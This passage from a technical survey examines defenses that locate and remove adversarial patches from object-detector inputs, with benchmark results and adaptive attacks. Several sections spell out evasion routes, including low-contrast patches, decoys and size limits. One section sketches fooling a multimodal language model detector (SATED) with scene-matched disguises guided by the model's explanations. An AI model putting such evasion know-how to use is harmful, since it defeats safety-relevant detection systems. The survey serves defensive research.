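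To compare image quality across regions, PAD compresses the image again as a JPEG and measures how much each region changes. JPEG rounds the numbers that describe an image to multiples of a step size. With a step of 10, a value of 37 becomes 40, and compressing it again at the same step leaves it at 40. A scene already compressed this way therefore hardly changes, while a patch pasted in later changes more.

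PAD averages the two heat maps with fixed weights and keeps the highest-valued share of the pixels in each image. It then uses the Segment Anything Model to divide the whole image into regions, and blacks out each region that overlaps enough with those pixels.

The mutual information formula may not measure what Jing and colleagues intend. Suppose two unrelated 16-pixel windows each contain 16 different levels. Each level occurs only once per window, so the level of a pixel in one window determines the level of the matching pixel in the other, and the formula gives 4 bits, the maximum for windows of this size. Two blank windows give zero. Larger windows reduce this problem, but even 2,500 pixels are few compared with the 65,536 possible pairs of levels.

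In PAD's published formulas, higher mutual information produces more heat, and PAD keeps the hottest pixels. Unless the code reverses the heat map, PAD would therefore favor busy regions over independent ones. Mutual information between two windows can't exceed the entropy of either, so if the map isn't reversed, a low-entropy patch could evade both Jedi and this part of PAD.

The quality contrast looks easier to remove. An attacker who submits digital files can compress the scene and the patch together. With a printed patch, the camera does much the same, since it records and compresses both in one photograph. Printing might still leave some difference.

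Jing and colleagues evaluated PAD on digital images with 11 patches from three earlier attacks: *DPATCH*, the patch by Thys and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues' GAN method. These attacks predate PAD, so nobody had designed the patches to evade it. The patches include noisy, printable and natural-looking ones, so they are a good test of whether PAD works on patches of different appearance, but a weak test of what an attacker who knows about PAD could do.

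### APEX and its hard cases

APEX, the defense by Wang and colleagues, builds on PAD's approach but first narrows the search by running the object detector with a low confidence threshold of 0.1 and examining only the resulting boxes. The low threshold is meant to catch people whose scores a patch has pushed below the usual threshold of about 0.5, since a patch rarely pushes a score all the way to zero. A tiny patch also takes up more of a cropped box than of the whole image, so its statistics stand out more.

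Within each box, APEX makes two heat maps. To make the first, it blurs the image, measures mutual information between neighboring areas, and gives extra weight to areas of high entropy. The second marks places where the strength or direction of brightness edges changes abruptly. APEX averages the two maps and keeps the highest-scoring 15% of pixels. It then masks each region from the Segment Anything Model that has more than 70% of its area in those pixels, and repaints the masked regions with a pretrained network.

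These settings imply a size limit. The hot pixels cover at most 15% of the box, so a region covering more than about 21% of the box can never be 70% hot ($0.15 / 0.7 \approx 0.214$). Under the published rule, APEX would leave a larger patch in place unless the segmentation model split it into smaller regions. APEX could also miss a patch that the model did not segment as a separate region. If the model merged a 4,000-pixel patch with a shirt into one 20,000-pixel region, that region could be only 20% hot. Wang and colleagues report failures when a patch's shape resembles the object it covers.

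The threshold is also relative, so a noisy but harmless decoy that filled the hottest 15% of the box would push the real patch below the cutoff. These are calculations from the method's description, not reported attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of patch that earlier localizers often miss. Two of these kinds were tiny patches, smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and irregular patches, which were three flower-shaped patches from an earlier attack. APEX located more of both than SAC, Jedi or PAD did, and SAC failed completely.

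APEX also did best on the third kind, patches that blend into the background, but the test was easier than that description suggests. The researchers selected images in which both the patch and the background had an entropy above 7 bits and many edges. Nobody optimized the patches to match the scenery, and two textures with high entropy and many edges can look very different. Every patch in this test also had more entropy than Jedi's looser budget allowed, so the results provide little evidence about low-entropy patches on low-entropy backgrounds.

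A physical test used an ordinary printed patch 28 centimeters square. At one meter, APEX reduced the patch's success rate against YOLOv3 from 29.71% to 3.74%. The patch was already weak without the defense, and nobody had adapted it to evade APEX.

### Attackers who know APEX

Wang and colleagues also wrote three adaptive attacks, each of which adds terms to the standard hiding loss. The first adds the number of boxes above a confidence threshold, since APEX never examines a patch outside its boxes. The second penalizes differences between the patch and a surrounding ring in a blurred image:

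$$L_{mi} = \sum_{c} \left[(\mu_c^{patch} - \mu_c^{ring})^2 + (\sigma_c^{patch} - \sigma_c^{ring})^2\right]$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of color channel $c$. The third attack uses both terms. Under all three, APEX restored average precision to slightly below its level against the ordinary attack. They explain that a loss term can weaken a patch's statistical traces but not remove them.

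The losses have weaknesses that could also explain this result. The first term counts boxes, so as printed it has no useful gradient to guide pixel changes that would remove one. The second term is called mutual information but only matches means and spreads, so random noise could satisfy it on a striped background with the same mean and spread. Neither term includes the edge map or the segmentation model, and no attack ran gradients through APEX as a whole.

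The extra computation does not protect APEX much either. Each pass through the training images took 18 seconds for the ordinary attack and 50 seconds for the slowest adaptive attack. Over 500 passes, that is about seven hours instead of two and a half, which is little extra time for a patch the attacker can reuse.

### Whether more statistics leave fewer options

Adding a statistic restricts the attacker further only if the localizer removes any region that scores high on even one statistic. The patch must then stay below every threshold at once. This rule also masks more clean regions. If two independent tests each flag 5% of clean regions, together they flag 9.75%.

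PAD and APEX average their heat maps instead, so a low score on one can offset a high score on the other. With a threshold of 0.6, a patch that scores 0.9 and 0.2 has an average of 0.55 and stays in the image. The attacker can concentrate on whichever statistic is easier to suppress.

Wang and colleagues switched off each of APEX's maps in turn. The table shows the share of patches APEX located and its false positive rate.

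| Heat maps | Ordinary: located | False positives | Naturalistic: located | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82.42% | 5.63% | 67.84% | 11.45% |
| Blur map only | 93.72% | 23.97% | 76.22% | 32.81% |
| Edge map only | 61.90% | 1.31% | 53.64% | 5.97% |

Adding the edge map to the blur map made APEX miss about 11 more of every 100 ordinary patches but cut false positives by three quarters. The edge map therefore made the defense more usable but did not make it harder to evade.

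Even when a patch has to pass every test, adding a few more may not make the attack much harder, because each differentiable statistic rules out only about one of the thousands of directions in which the patch can change. Extra statistics help the defender more when lowering one raises another. For example, merging colors lowers entropy but can leave sharp edges between the remaining colors, which gradient smoothing would detect.

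Some patterns score low on both entropy and differences between neighboring pixels. For example, a 50-by-50 window could have 20 columns at brightness 100, 20 columns at 150, and a gradual change across the 10 columns between them. Its entropy is about 2.2 bits, far below Jedi's stricter budget, and no two neighboring pixels differ by more than 5 levels. A pattern this simple may not fool any task model, and adding detail brings it closer to one threshold or the other. None of these teams optimized a patch for low entropy and smoothness together, so it is unknown how much useful detail would fit below both thresholds.

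## Independent re-tests on screen and in print

Most adaptive scores for localizers come from the teams that designed the localizers. Zheng and colleagues ran the largest comparison by a team with no defense of its own to promote, testing 11 defenses on 11 object detectors. Smaller re-tests come from teams proposing rival defenses, who have some interest in making the older ones look weak.

### A common test for nine localizers

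Nine of the 11 defenses localize and remove patches. The other two, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified. Zheng and colleagues used 13 attacks to make 94 patches. They ran eight of the attacks against every detector, which gave 88 patches, and the other five against one or two detectors each. Pasting every patch into 1,000 photographs from COCO and INRIA gave 94,000 images. Most of the patches are meant to hide people, and every person in a photograph gets a copy.

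They call this a worst-case test because each attacker knows the detector's parameters. But the attackers don't account for the defense when making the patches, so the main results are non-adaptive. The table shows person AP averaged over the 11 detectors, calculated from their published scores. For each detector, the last column counts only the patch that lowered its AP the most with that defense running.

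| Defense | What the localizer looks for | All patches | Most damaging patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| PAD | Contrast with the surroundings | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, as a class of object | 75.9 | 64.7 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Sharp pixel changes | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | Patches, as a class of object | 63.1 | 48.2 |
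| Segment and Complete | Pixels that a segmenter marks | 60.9 | 41.5 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 36.6 |
| DIFFender | Areas that a diffusion model flags | 56.2 | 40.8 |

An attacker who knows which defense is running can try several existing patches on a copy of it and keep the best one. The last column shows the effect of this selection, which needs no new optimization. NutNet drops 7 points, PAD 10, Segment and Complete 19, and Local Gradients Smoothing 20. Part of each drop may come from choosing patches that are stronger against any defense.

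The published undefended average AP, 30.74%, looks too low. Undefended AP averages 51.9% over the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues report separately. Even if the other three attacks that ran on every detector had cut AP to zero, the average over all eight would be about 32%. Against the published baseline, even Segment and Complete appears to have doubled AP, but on the five attacks it raised AP by 9 points on average, while PAD and NutNet each raised it by about 25.

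The averages also seem to leave out patches made for only one or two detectors. One of these, a rectangular patch called AdvCloak, left Segment and Complete with an AP of 4.17%. NutNet did best against AdvCloak, with an AP of 64.14%.

### What the benchmark's adaptive attacks can show

Zheng and colleagues tested five defenses (Segment and Complete, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet) with the adaptive attack from each defense's own paper. For the other four, they wrote new attacks whose loss included either the localizer's output or a proxy penalty. They plotted the scores and concluded that PAD stayed relatively robust while Segment and Complete was easy to bypass.

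Reusing the attack from a defense's own paper also carries over that attack's weaknesses. Jedi did well in the benchmark, but the attack from its paper lowers entropy by merging randomly chosen colors, which is a crude search. The benchmark therefore confirms that this attack fails against Jedi but adds little evidence about stronger attacks.

Zheng and colleagues also found DIFFender harder to attack than NutNet, and attribute this to the randomness of its diffusion model. Athalye and colleagues had already listed randomness among the ways a defense can obscure its gradients. An attacker can often overcome this randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, so it may only increase the computation the attack needs.

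PAD's result is the hardest to interpret because the attack replaced gradients through the Segment Anything Model with a proxy penalty, which did not measure whether PAD was still masking the patch. A patch could keep the penalty low and still stand out in PAD's heat maps.

An attacker may not need gradients through the segmentation model. PAD masks a region only if enough of it overlaps the highest-valued pixels in a combined heat map, which PAD computes with fixed formulas. Lowering the patch's values in that map would be enough to keep PAD from masking it. To do this, the attacker could write differentiable versions of the formulas, which Zheng and colleagues did not try.

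PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so a gradient-free search that tests 10,000 candidate patches on one image would take about 83 hours. That is an obstacle for a benchmark covering many defenses, but less of one for an attacker who needs a single reusable patch.

Even in the non-adaptive tests, PAD performed badly against one patch. With PAD running, CenterNet's AP averaged 69.03% across patches but fell to 40.99% against the worst one, compared with 91.77% on clean images. PAD may still be harder to evade than a segmenter, but the benchmark did not test it against an attack that used feedback on its progress.

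### Why segmenters miss natural-looking patches

The benchmark includes Hu and colleagues' GAN patch and Lin and colleagues' diffusion patch, both of which look like a dog. Segment and Complete made no difference against the GAN patch, and most other defenses gained only a few points, partly because these patches do less damage and so leave less to recover. The next table corrects for this by showing the share of lost AP that each defense restored, with the loss measured from the undefended detectors' 92.70% on clean images. T-SEA is an attack designed to make patches that also work on other detectors, and its patches don't look natural.

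| | T-SEA | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP lost without a defense, in points | 56.1 | 19.2 | 21.5 |
| PAD | 66% | 50% | 62% |
| NutNet | 56% | 37% | 47% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 40% | 13% |
| Ad-YOLO | 35% | 10% | 4% |
| Segment and Complete | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| DIFFender | 20% | −31% | 4% |

PAD restored nearly as large a share against the diffusion patch as against T-SEA. The three localizers trained on examples of patches (NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO, and Segment and Complete) did far worse against the diffusion patch.

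Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to fine detail (high frequencies). They held that ordinary patches have unusual fine detail, while naturalistic ones resemble their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequency content of both kinds of patch and found little difference.

They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the features a fixed network extracts from them. A higher FID means the sets are less alike. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID between T-SEA patches and those by Thys and colleagues was 56.6, while the GAN and diffusion patches each had an FID of at least 138 with every other kind. They conclude that localizers miss naturalistic patches because these come from a different distribution than the patches the localizers were built to detect.

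Their figures also suggest that naturalistic patches do not pass as ordinary scenery. On Faster R-CNN, the two naturalistic kinds were 156 and 159 from clean samples, while the three ordinary kinds were between 91 and 127. By this measure, the naturalistic patches resembled neither clean images nor the usual patches. A localizer that learns only what clean images look like should have a better chance of finding them, which fits NutNet's results.

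One exception supports the same explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that TC-EGA, an attack that produces repeating textures, made patches against YOLOv2 that were unusually far from all the others, although they don't look natural. NAPGuard's AP was 47.48% against TC-EGA and 72.87% against T-SEA.

Jing and colleagues counted a patch as found if a mask covered at least half of it, and they saw an even sharper contrast. In a set of street scenes, Segment and Complete found every noise patch but only 0.4% to 4.1% of patches with three natural-looking designs.

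If the training distribution is the problem, retraining should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three localizers on 60% of their images. Segment and Complete improved from 68.50% to 76.48% against the diffusion patch, and from 4.17% to 71.29% against AdvCloak, which they kept out of the training data. The average gain over the three localizers and seven attacks was 15.09 points. Segment and Complete's gain against AdvCloak accounts for about a fifth of the total gain, and without it the average is 12.5 points.

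More training data does not always help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs, its score against AdvCloak fell from 52.21% to 43.85%. They report no adaptive attack on any retrained localizer, so an attacker might find another kind of patch that the new training set lacks.

### Several patches and false people

Zheng and colleagues also tested one, two and three T-SEA patches. With Segment and Complete protecting YOLOv3, AP fell from 61.92% with one patch to 57.33% with three. The undefended score fell about as much, from 32.20% to 27.14%, so the defense's gain stayed close to 30 points. PAD, NutNet and NAPGuard also kept nearly all of their gain. Extra copies made the attack slightly stronger but no harder to find. This agrees with the earlier evidence that splitting a patch helps mainly when the attacker optimizes the pieces to work together.

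Their test of appearing attacks used one patch, made on YOLOv2, that causes detectors to report a person. Every such detection is false, so a lower AP is better. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six detectors. Segment and Complete cut it from 35.43% to 18.23% on YOLOv2 but left it about the same on YOLOv3.

### A joint attack on two segmenters

Feng and colleagues later revised their work on the three-rule filter for driving scenes as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2024). They describe removal defenses as a family in which an "oracle", their name for the localizer, marks the pixels that don't belong in a natural image. Their new attack optimizes one patch against the oracle and the object detector together.

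The attack used patches of 100 by 100 pixels to cut mAP on COCO from 53.6% to 6.2% with Segment and Complete running. It cut mAP on PASCAL VOC from 68.9% to 7.0% with PatchZero running.

These scores give a rough upper limit on the share of robustness retained. For a given defended score against ordinary patches, the share is highest when the undefended score is zero. If Segment and Complete scored 45.0% against ordinary patches, as it did when Liu and colleagues tested it on COCO, it retained at most 6.2/45.0, or 14%, compared with 97% in their test. If PatchZero scored 41.5%, as in its own paper, it retained at most 17%, compared with the 82% that follows from *PatchZero*'s results on the same dataset.

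The score of 6.2% is also below the 14.4% that Liu and colleagues' undefended detector scored against ordinary patches. The detectors may differ, but this suggests that the patch lost little of its strength by evading the segmenter. Unlike an end-to-end attack, a joint objective need not stall when the mask covers the whole patch.

In the same paper, Feng and colleagues propose SemPrior, a defense that gives the localizer explicit knowledge of what scenes contain, because they think trained segmenters learn too little of it. They also designed the attack, so SemPrior needs an outside test as much as the segmenters did.

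### Limiting contrast to evade a spectral defense

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested a fixed-statistic localizer with an attack that is certain to keep the patch's interior below the detection threshold. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses a wavelet transform, which measures brightness changes at several scales. At the finest scale, it takes each 2-by-2 block of pixels,

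$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

and computes three differences:

$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c), \qquad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b), \qquad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

They respond to changes from left to right, top to bottom, and along the diagonals. The block's intensity is the square root of the sum of their squares. The transform then repeats the calculation on a half-size version of the image, and so on for three levels.

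ASD smooths the intensities and marks any area above $2^{i-1}\theta$ at level $i$, with $\theta = 0.17$. It blurs every area marked at any level, so the attacker has to stay below all the thresholds. PAD and APEX instead average their heat maps. ASD also runs the detector on several versions of the image, including the original, and merges the boxes. This helps against attacks that hide objects, but a false object in any version could survive the merging.

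A block with a black left half and a white right half has an intensity of 1, far above the threshold of 0.17. If the halves have brightness 0.415 and 0.585, the intensity is exactly 0.17, which does not exceed the threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that a change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can't produce an intensity above $2^i\varepsilon$ at level $i$. Keeping every patch pixel within $\theta/2$ of mid-gray therefore keeps the inside of the patch from exceeding any threshold, whatever the pattern. The patch's border could still trigger the filter.

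They tried three adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN using the patch by Thys and colleagues. One ran gradients through the whole pipeline, one added a penalty on wavelet intensity to the loss, and one limited the brightness range as above. AP was 36.99% without a defense and 83.75% with ASD against the non-adaptive patch.

| Attack | AP with ASD | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 71.68 | 74% |
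| Intensity penalty | 71.85 | 75% |
| Limited brightness range | 58.78 | 47% |

The range limit did the most damage, even though it needs no gradient from the localizer. ASD can't mark the inside of such a patch, so most of the 22-point gap between 36.99% and 58.78% probably comes from the limit weakening the patch by lowering its contrast. A patch centered on the color of the wearer's clothing, instead of mid-gray, might lose less strength.

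To address this weakness, Zhang and colleagues combine ASD with a detector trained to tolerate small changes to every pixel. The combination's AP was 88.00% under the strongest of the three attacks, compared with 55.46% for the retrained detector alone. Its AP was 62.04% against a patch designed for T-shirts, which covers more of the body. The combination requires retraining the task model, so it loses a practical advantage of removal defenses.

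The penalty attack used a single weight, and a different one might have balanced the two goals better and done more damage. No attack combined the wavelet penalty with a brightness range between 0.17 and the full scale.

### Why verdicts on Segment and Complete differ

In Liu and colleagues' test, an adaptive attacker hardly weakened the defense, but other teams found that it barely worked against some patches that weren't designed to evade it. The table gives mAP, or AP where people are the only class.

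| Test | Patch and images | Detector | Attack on the defense | No defense | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100-pixel squares, COCO | Faster R-CNN | End to end | 14.4 | 44.0 |
| Jing and colleagues | Masked PGD, PASCAL VOC | Faster R-CNN | None | 10.90 | 62.81 |
| Jing and colleagues | T-SEA, INRIA | YOLOv2 | None | 17.05 | 17.60 |
| Zheng and colleagues | T-SEA, COCO and INRIA | Average of 11 | None | 36.57 | 48.79 |
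| Zhang and colleagues | Thys and colleagues, INRIA | Faster R-CNN | End to end | 36.99 | 57.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thys and colleagues, INRIA | Faster R-CNN, retrained to tolerate small changes | End to end | 55.46 | 55.46 |
| Feng and colleagues | 100-pixel squares, COCO | Object detector | Joint objective | – | 6.2 |

Much of the disagreement is unrelated to adaptive attacks. Jing and colleagues' two results both come from non-adaptive attacks, but the defense gained 52 points in one and less than one point in the other. Masked PGD is the standard gradient attack confined to a patch, much like the attack that produced the segmenter's training data. T-SEA makes universal patches to hide people, and the benchmark's version also penalizes roughness. A universal patch is usually weaker than one made for a single image, but a segmenter trained on image-specific patches may not detect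 it.

The benefit of a defense also depends on the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested the published segmenter with an ordinary Faster R-CNN and with a version retrained to tolerate small changes. It added 21 points on the ordinary detector and nothing on the retrained one. Fooling the retrained detector takes a different pattern, and the team measured stronger wavelet intensities in patches made against it. Its scores were the same with and without the segmenter, which suggests that the segmenter marked almost none of these patches.

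Liu and colleagues placed one patch at random in each image and scored all 80 or so COCO classes, while the benchmark put a patch on every person and scored only people. Each mask in the benchmark therefore covers part of an object that counts toward the score.

A difference in attack loss explains the most direct conflict. Feng and colleagues used the same dataset and patch size as Liu and colleagues, but attacked the segmenter and detector with a joint objective instead of relying on gradients through the whole pipeline. The benchmark complicates this explanation a little, because Zheng and colleagues reused Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack with the published weights and still got past the defense. Their universal patches, which targeted people, may have differed enough from the segmenter's training patches that a weaker loss was sufficient.

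Zhang and colleagues' results for other defenses support the same conclusion. NAPGuard did much better than Segment and Complete in the benchmark's non-adaptive tests, but it scored 47.00% under their adaptive attacks on the ordinary Faster R-CNN, against 57.72% for Segment and Complete. NAPGuard was the only older localizer they attacked with a separate loss term for its score. For Jedi, as for Segment and Complete, they treated the whole defense as an identity function on the backward pass, which gives the attack no information about how to avoid the mask. Jedi's 64.40%, the best score in that test, is therefore probably too high.

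Individual scores in these tests are also noisy. With Local Gradients Smoothing running, AP was 24.76%, 12 points below the undefended score, although the filter barely affected clean images. Most likely, the attack on the undefended detector had not reached full strength.

### Asking a language model to find the patch

Jing and colleagues propose SATED, which neither trains on patches nor relies on image statistics. It gives a multimodal language model, which handles both text and pictures, the image and a written description of patches as small areas that are meant to mislead and don't fit the scene. The model lists suspicious areas, checks whether each is related to its surroundings, and reconsiders those that are. It then outputs boxes and points, which a version of the Segment Anything Model uses to draw the mask. An image editing model repaints the masked area.

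Against existing patches, SATED worked better than any other defense in the comparison. On YOLOv8, mAP with SATED was at least 90.6% against all 11 patches tested, but it fell as low as 70.7% with PAD and 50.5% with Jedi.

They report that an adaptive attack on SATED had "almost no attack effect", but describe neither the attack nor its scores. A failed attack would be unsurprising even if SATED were easy to evade, because the model answers in words and coordinates, and the gradient from the final detection can't pass back through that text without some substitute.

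An attacker may be able to exploit the check that protects ordinary objects. If the model leaves areas that belong in the scene in place, a patch designed as a shirt print or a shop sign is more likely to stay in the image. The attacker could judge whether a design works from the model's explanations, without using gradients. SATED already finds several natural-looking patches, so the disguise would probably have to suit the particular scene, which is harder with a patch made for many images.

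### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 photographs of them with a phone, at 3, 6 and 9 meters, at five light levels and from angles across a half circle. That is 18 photographs per kind of patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

The patches weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 meters. Brighter light also weakened the attack and helped the defenses. The defenses did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles, presumably because the patch is most clearly visible to the camera from there.

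Most defenses that worked on screen also worked in print, but several that had done worse than PAD on screen did better than it in print. PAD still found the printed patches, but it often masked people too. It always keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in an image. If printing reduces the difference in image quality between patch and scene, more of those pixels may fall on people, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

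On the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, Jing and colleagues report that SATED reduced the attack success rate from 7.97% with no defense to 2.25%. The segmenter that Liu and colleagues trained on APRICOT reduced it from the same 7.97% to 2.17%. If both teams used the same 138 photographs, the two results differ by less than one photograph. This is still a good result for SATED, which was not trained on printed patches.

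Zhang and colleagues tested whole garments of two adversarial kinds, one with a repeating texture and one with a camouflage pattern, using 192 video frames for each. The clothing's makers had optimized both against an undefended Faster R-CNN. The table shows average precision (AP).

| Defense | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.80 | 5.94 |
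| NAPGuard | 12.96 | 4.62 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 0.44 | 98.83 |
| ASD | 85.94 | 18.95 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |

An attacker who knows the defense could exploit these differences just by choosing what to wear. Camouflage defeats Segment and Complete, and the repeating texture defeats Local Gradients Smoothing. Of these localizers, only Jedi worked against both. The retrained detector scored at least 99% on both without any localizer, but nobody had optimized the clothes against it.

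None of these printed patches or garments was made to attack a localizer. The nearest case is DorPatch, which He and colleagues designed to get around PatchCleanser's masking and then printed, but PatchCleanser has no localizer. Zhang and colleagues argue that digital tests are harder for a defense because manufacturing, light and distance usually weaken a patch. This is reasonable for ordinary patches, but it doesn't show how much of a joint attack's effect would survive printing.

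Printing and photography should degrade faint patterns more than strong ones, because a fixed amount of noise hides a larger part of a fainter pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that they reduce contrast to 60% and add random errors of about 5 brightness levels. A pattern that varies by 128 levels either way would keep 77 levels, about 15 times the error, while one that varies by 16 levels would keep fewer than 10, about twice the error. A faint patch also has to match the surface around it, and a change of light can spoil the match if the print and the surface reflect light differently.

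Printing could help the attacker in one respect, because blur and distance soften the sharp edges and fine detail that several localizers use to find patches. Dutta and Zhang tested printed patches but ran no defense, so their results can't show whether this happens.
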